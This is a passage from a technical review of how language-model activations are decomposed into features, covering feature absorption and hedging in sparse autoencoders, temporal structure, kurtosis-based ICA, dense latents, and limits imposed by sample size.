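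Their proof uses a number δ, from 0 to 1, for the degree of absorption. In the dog example, the "animal" feature would have the reading vector A − δB, and the "dog" feature the writing vector B + δA. On a dog, the "animal" code is 1 − δ and the "dog" code is 1. The "dog" feature adds back the part of A that the "animal" feature leaves out, so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The L1 penalty is 2 − δ, so more absorption always lowers the training loss. At full absorption the penalty is 1 instead of 1.41, because the proof does not fix the length of the writing vectors.

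A general feature's code can shrink when a specific feature is present, even if the specific feature does not always imply the general one. In a simulation where the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's code was 1 when that feature was present alone and 0.67 when both were present.

The researchers looked for absorption in language models using the first letters of words, because they could check the right answer for every token. One SAE feature for Gemma 2 2B was active on tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction of a supervised classifier, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a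 similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. When the researchers removed that component from the "short" feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

"A is for Absorption" found absorption in every SAE it tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Its measure probably understates the problem because it counts only cases in which the general feature does not activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place. But the paper tested only spelling, and it is less clear how often absorption affects categories such as "animal".

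Tests based on top examples can miss absorption. The strongest examples of the "starts with S" feature all begin with S, so the label looks correct even though the feature doesn't activate on "short". Sparse probing is more likely to detect this failure because it uses every labelled example.

### Feature hedging

Making the SAE smaller reduces absorption, but *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with too few features mixes correlated sources.

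Suppose an SAE has room for "animal" but not for "dog", and 20% of animals are dogs. If the "animal" feature writes only the animal direction A, the missing dog direction B adds 1 to the squared error for each dog, or 0.20 per animal on average. If the feature writes A + 0.2B, the error is 0.64 for each dog and 0.04 for each other animal, or 0.16 on average. The mixture reconstructs the activations better, although it represents neither category exactly. In a simulation with these proportions, Chanin and colleagues found that the feature's similarity to the second source was about a quarter of its similarity to the first.

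Squared reconstruction error causes hedging. It depends only on second-order information here, so hedging gives a sparse method some of PCA's tendency to mix sources. If two sources tend not to occur together, the feature for one includes a negative amount of the other. A stronger sparsity penalty can prevent hedging between weakly correlated sources, but it does not help when one source implies the other or when the two tend not to occur together.

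To measure hedging in real SAEs, the researchers added 64 features to a trained SAE and continued training both it and an unmodified copy. If the old features had contained parts of the new ones, their directions should change as the new features took over those parts. The researchers measured this change and subtracted the change along 64 random directions. Hedging was far greater in small SAEs but was above zero even in the largest, which had 65,536 features.

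The random directions make zero hard to reach, though. Old and new features both lie mostly in directions where the activations vary, so the new features are likely to overlap somewhat with the changes in the old ones even without hedging. The steep fall with SAE size is therefore better evidence of hedging than the failure to reach zero.

In one example of hedging, a single feature added to an SAE learned to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most of this new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets.

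Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but their first group of features behaves like a small SAE, so it shows more hedging. Chanin and colleagues gave the smaller groups less weight during training so that the two errors would partly cancel. This improved scores on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, although Chanin found the perturbation test unreliable in a later audit. Chanin and colleagues do not expect any single weighting to remove both problems.

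### Dependence over time

A feature's value also depends on its values at earlier tokens, because a text usually stays on one topic for many tokens. PCA, ICA and ordinary SAEs don't use this, because their objectives don't depend on token order.

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) makes this assumption explicit by rewriting the SAE objective as a probability model, much as Olshausen did for sparse coding. In this model, the codes at different tokens are independent, and the number of active features has the same distribution throughout a text.

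Language-model activations do not behave like this. Lubana and colleagues found that the activations at the 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. Some of this would happen with any text, because 500 vectors can span 500 dimensions and activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations locally also rose as the text went on, whereas it stayed almost constant in artificial data built without such a trend.

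The increase matters for an SAE that allows only a fixed number of active features. Lubana and colleagues proved that if this number is no larger than the local dimension of the data, an accurate SAE must switch between sets of features even for activations that are very close together. They suggest this switching is one cause of feature splitting.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides each activation into a part that is predictable from the preceding activations and a perpendicular part that is new. Only the new part has to be sparse. They report that the predictable part follows slow changes, such as the boundaries between events in a story, which existing SAEs capture poorly. People use these categories too, but a list of a feature's strongest tokens is unlikely to reveal them.

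We can even use the order of tokens to identify sources that ICA cannot. Suppose two independent Gaussian sources each have variance 1, and the correlation between a source's values at neighbouring tokens is 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second. If we rotate them by 45 degrees, the new coordinates are still independent at any one token. But the covariance between one coordinate at a token and the other at the next token is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, whereas for the original sources it is 0. We can therefore find the rotation from covariances alone if we include those between neighbouring tokens. A topic probably changes more slowly than a part of speech, so this might help with language.

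### Gaussian and dense sources

Without such extra information, ICA can still isolate the non-Gaussian sources with enough data, but it returns arbitrary mixtures of any Gaussian ones. This mixing may be why Liu and Han's annotators struggled to label the components with the lowest kurtosis.

A source can also be hard to find because it is active too often. If a source is either on or off, and is on for a fraction p of tokens, its excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

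| Share of tokens on which the source is on | 1% | 5% | 10% | 21% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 95 | 15 | 5.1 | 0 | −2 |

When an on/off source is on 21% of the time, a search based on kurtosis cannot distinguish it from a Gaussian. Log-cosh is hardly better, since it averages 0.367 for the source and 0.375 for a Gaussian. Skewness would still reveal the source, since it is 1.4 for the source and 0 for a Gaussian.

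Language models seem to contain directions that are active this often. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied SAE features active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether these were accidents of training, they removed the subspace of the dense features from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on the rest. It learned far fewer dense features than an SAE trained after they removed the subspace of an equal number of sparse features. The dense features therefore reflect something in the activations.

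Many of the SAE features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE's codes cannot be negative, so it needs two features to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, while ICA and PCA need only one component.

Some dense features matched recognisable categories, including position within a sentence or paragraph, part of speech, and the first letter of words the model was about to predict. Others reconstructed the first principal component, which PCA finds by design. Still others helped control how uncertain the model's predictions were, and the researchers could not interpret these from the tokens they were active on.

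The hardest pairs to label were those whose meaning seemed to change with the text. One pair appeared to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues tested this by adding each direction to the model's activations and asking a language model which side of the pair the new text resembled. This judge was unsure in 4% of cases when given examples from the same passage, and in 71% when given examples from other passages. The directions may track whatever the current passage is about, in which case no fixed label would be right, whichever method found the direction. However, Sun and colleagues cannot rule out a general meaning that is difficult to describe.

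### Extreme activations

A direction can also be strongly non-Gaussian but carry little information about a text. For example, the very long activations that Liu and Han handled with row normalisation often belong to the first token of a passage. Many attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between tokens) attend to that token when no other token is relevant.

Suppose one token in 1,024 has a large value along some direction and the rest are near zero. The formula for on-off sources gives this direction an excess kurtosis of about 1,000, more than three times that of the "after" component. A search for non-Gaussian directions would strongly favor this direction, even though it might only mark where a passage starts.

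The size of the large value does not affect this figure, because kurtosis is calculated after scaling to variance 1. The direction therefore stays highly non-Gaussian after row normalisation if these tokens' activations still point the same way.

### Non-Gaussian directions in pure noise

With too little data, even pure noise has directions that look non-Gaussian. In *Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions* (2018), Bickel, Kur and Nadler studied independent Gaussian data with p dimensions and n samples. What a search can find depends on the ratio p/n as both numbers grow:

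- If p/n grows without limit, some projection of the noise will approximate any distribution one likes.
- If p/n approaches a positive constant, some non-Gaussian distributions can still appear, but not all.
- If p/n approaches zero, every projection looks Gaussian.

Kurtosis needs even more data. Each point of Gaussian noise lies about √p from the origin. If we project all the data onto the direction of one point, that point has a value of about √p while the others look like a standard Gaussian. This one point adds about (√p)⁴/n = p²/n to the average fourth power, so p²/n must also be small. The table applies both conditions to some of the datasets described earlier.

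| Data | Dimensions | Samples | p/n | Excess kurtosis from one point of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, smallest fit | 768 | 1,000 | 0.77 | 590 |
| GPT-2 Small, largest fit | 768 | 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B, all dimensions | 2,304 | 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 5.3 |
| fastText embeddings | 300 | 50,000 | 0.006 | 1.8 |

The smallest GPT-2 fit fails both conditions, although it converged on nine layers. The word embeddings are much safer, since Yamagiwa and colleagues found a median excess kurtosis in each language well above the 1.8 that one point of noise could produce.

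Gemma is a borderline case. Liu and Han reduce the risk by using log-cosh and by using fewer components for difficult layers, but an excess kurtosis of 3 or 4 in a full 2,304-dimensional fit would still be weak evidence of structure.

The samples are also less independent than Bickel and colleagues' theory assumes. Liu and Han took their million activations from about 10,000 documents, roughly 100 from each. A phrase repeated throughout one document could produce a heavy tail that would not appear in other text.

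Random directions are not a suitable baseline for this problem, because they show what a typical direction looks like, while ICA searches for the most non-Gaussian ones. It would be fairer to compare against ICA run on Gaussian noise with the same covariance and number of samples. Researchers could also fit ICA on one set of documents and measure the kurtosis of its components on another. A direction that looked non-Gaussian only because of a few chance points in the first set would look Gaussian in the second.

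### Independence or sparsity

ICA can find readable components in data whose categories are clearly dependent, so independence may not be the reason it works. Neuroscientists have debated this in the case of brain scans. In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Not Select for Independence* (2009), Daubechies and colleagues used artificial data to argue that FastICA and Bell and Sejnowski's Infomax succeed on brain scans because they handle sparse components well, whether or not the components are independent.

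Calhoun and colleagues replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* (2013) that the experiments did not establish this claim and that the algorithms, as designed, find the sources that are as independent as possible.

Independence and sparsity are hard to separate as explanations of ICA's success because they often predict the same directions. Suppose two sources are each active 5% of the time, with random signs, but never together, which makes them dependent. Each source has an excess kurtosis of 17, compared with 7 for a 45-degree mixture, so a search for sparse directions recovers the sources. But the source axes are also much more independent than the mixtures, with mutual information of 0.004 bits compared with 0.47, so ICA's success here would support both explanations.

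Light-tailed sources can distinguish between the explanations. For two independent uniform sources, the L1 penalty is lower for their mixtures than for the sources themselves, whereas FastICA recovers the sources. Word embeddings do not provide this test, because all the ICA axes that Yamagiwa and colleagues found were heavy-tailed.

When two sources are correlated, ICA cannot return both, but sparse dictionary learning does not require its codes to be uncorrelated. In Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso's simulations, an SAE with enough features recovered both sources. If human categories are often correlated but seldom imply one another, that is a reason to prefer a sparse method that does not whiten the data. Where one category implies another, as "dog" implies "animal", independence and sparsity both favour splitting the broader category.
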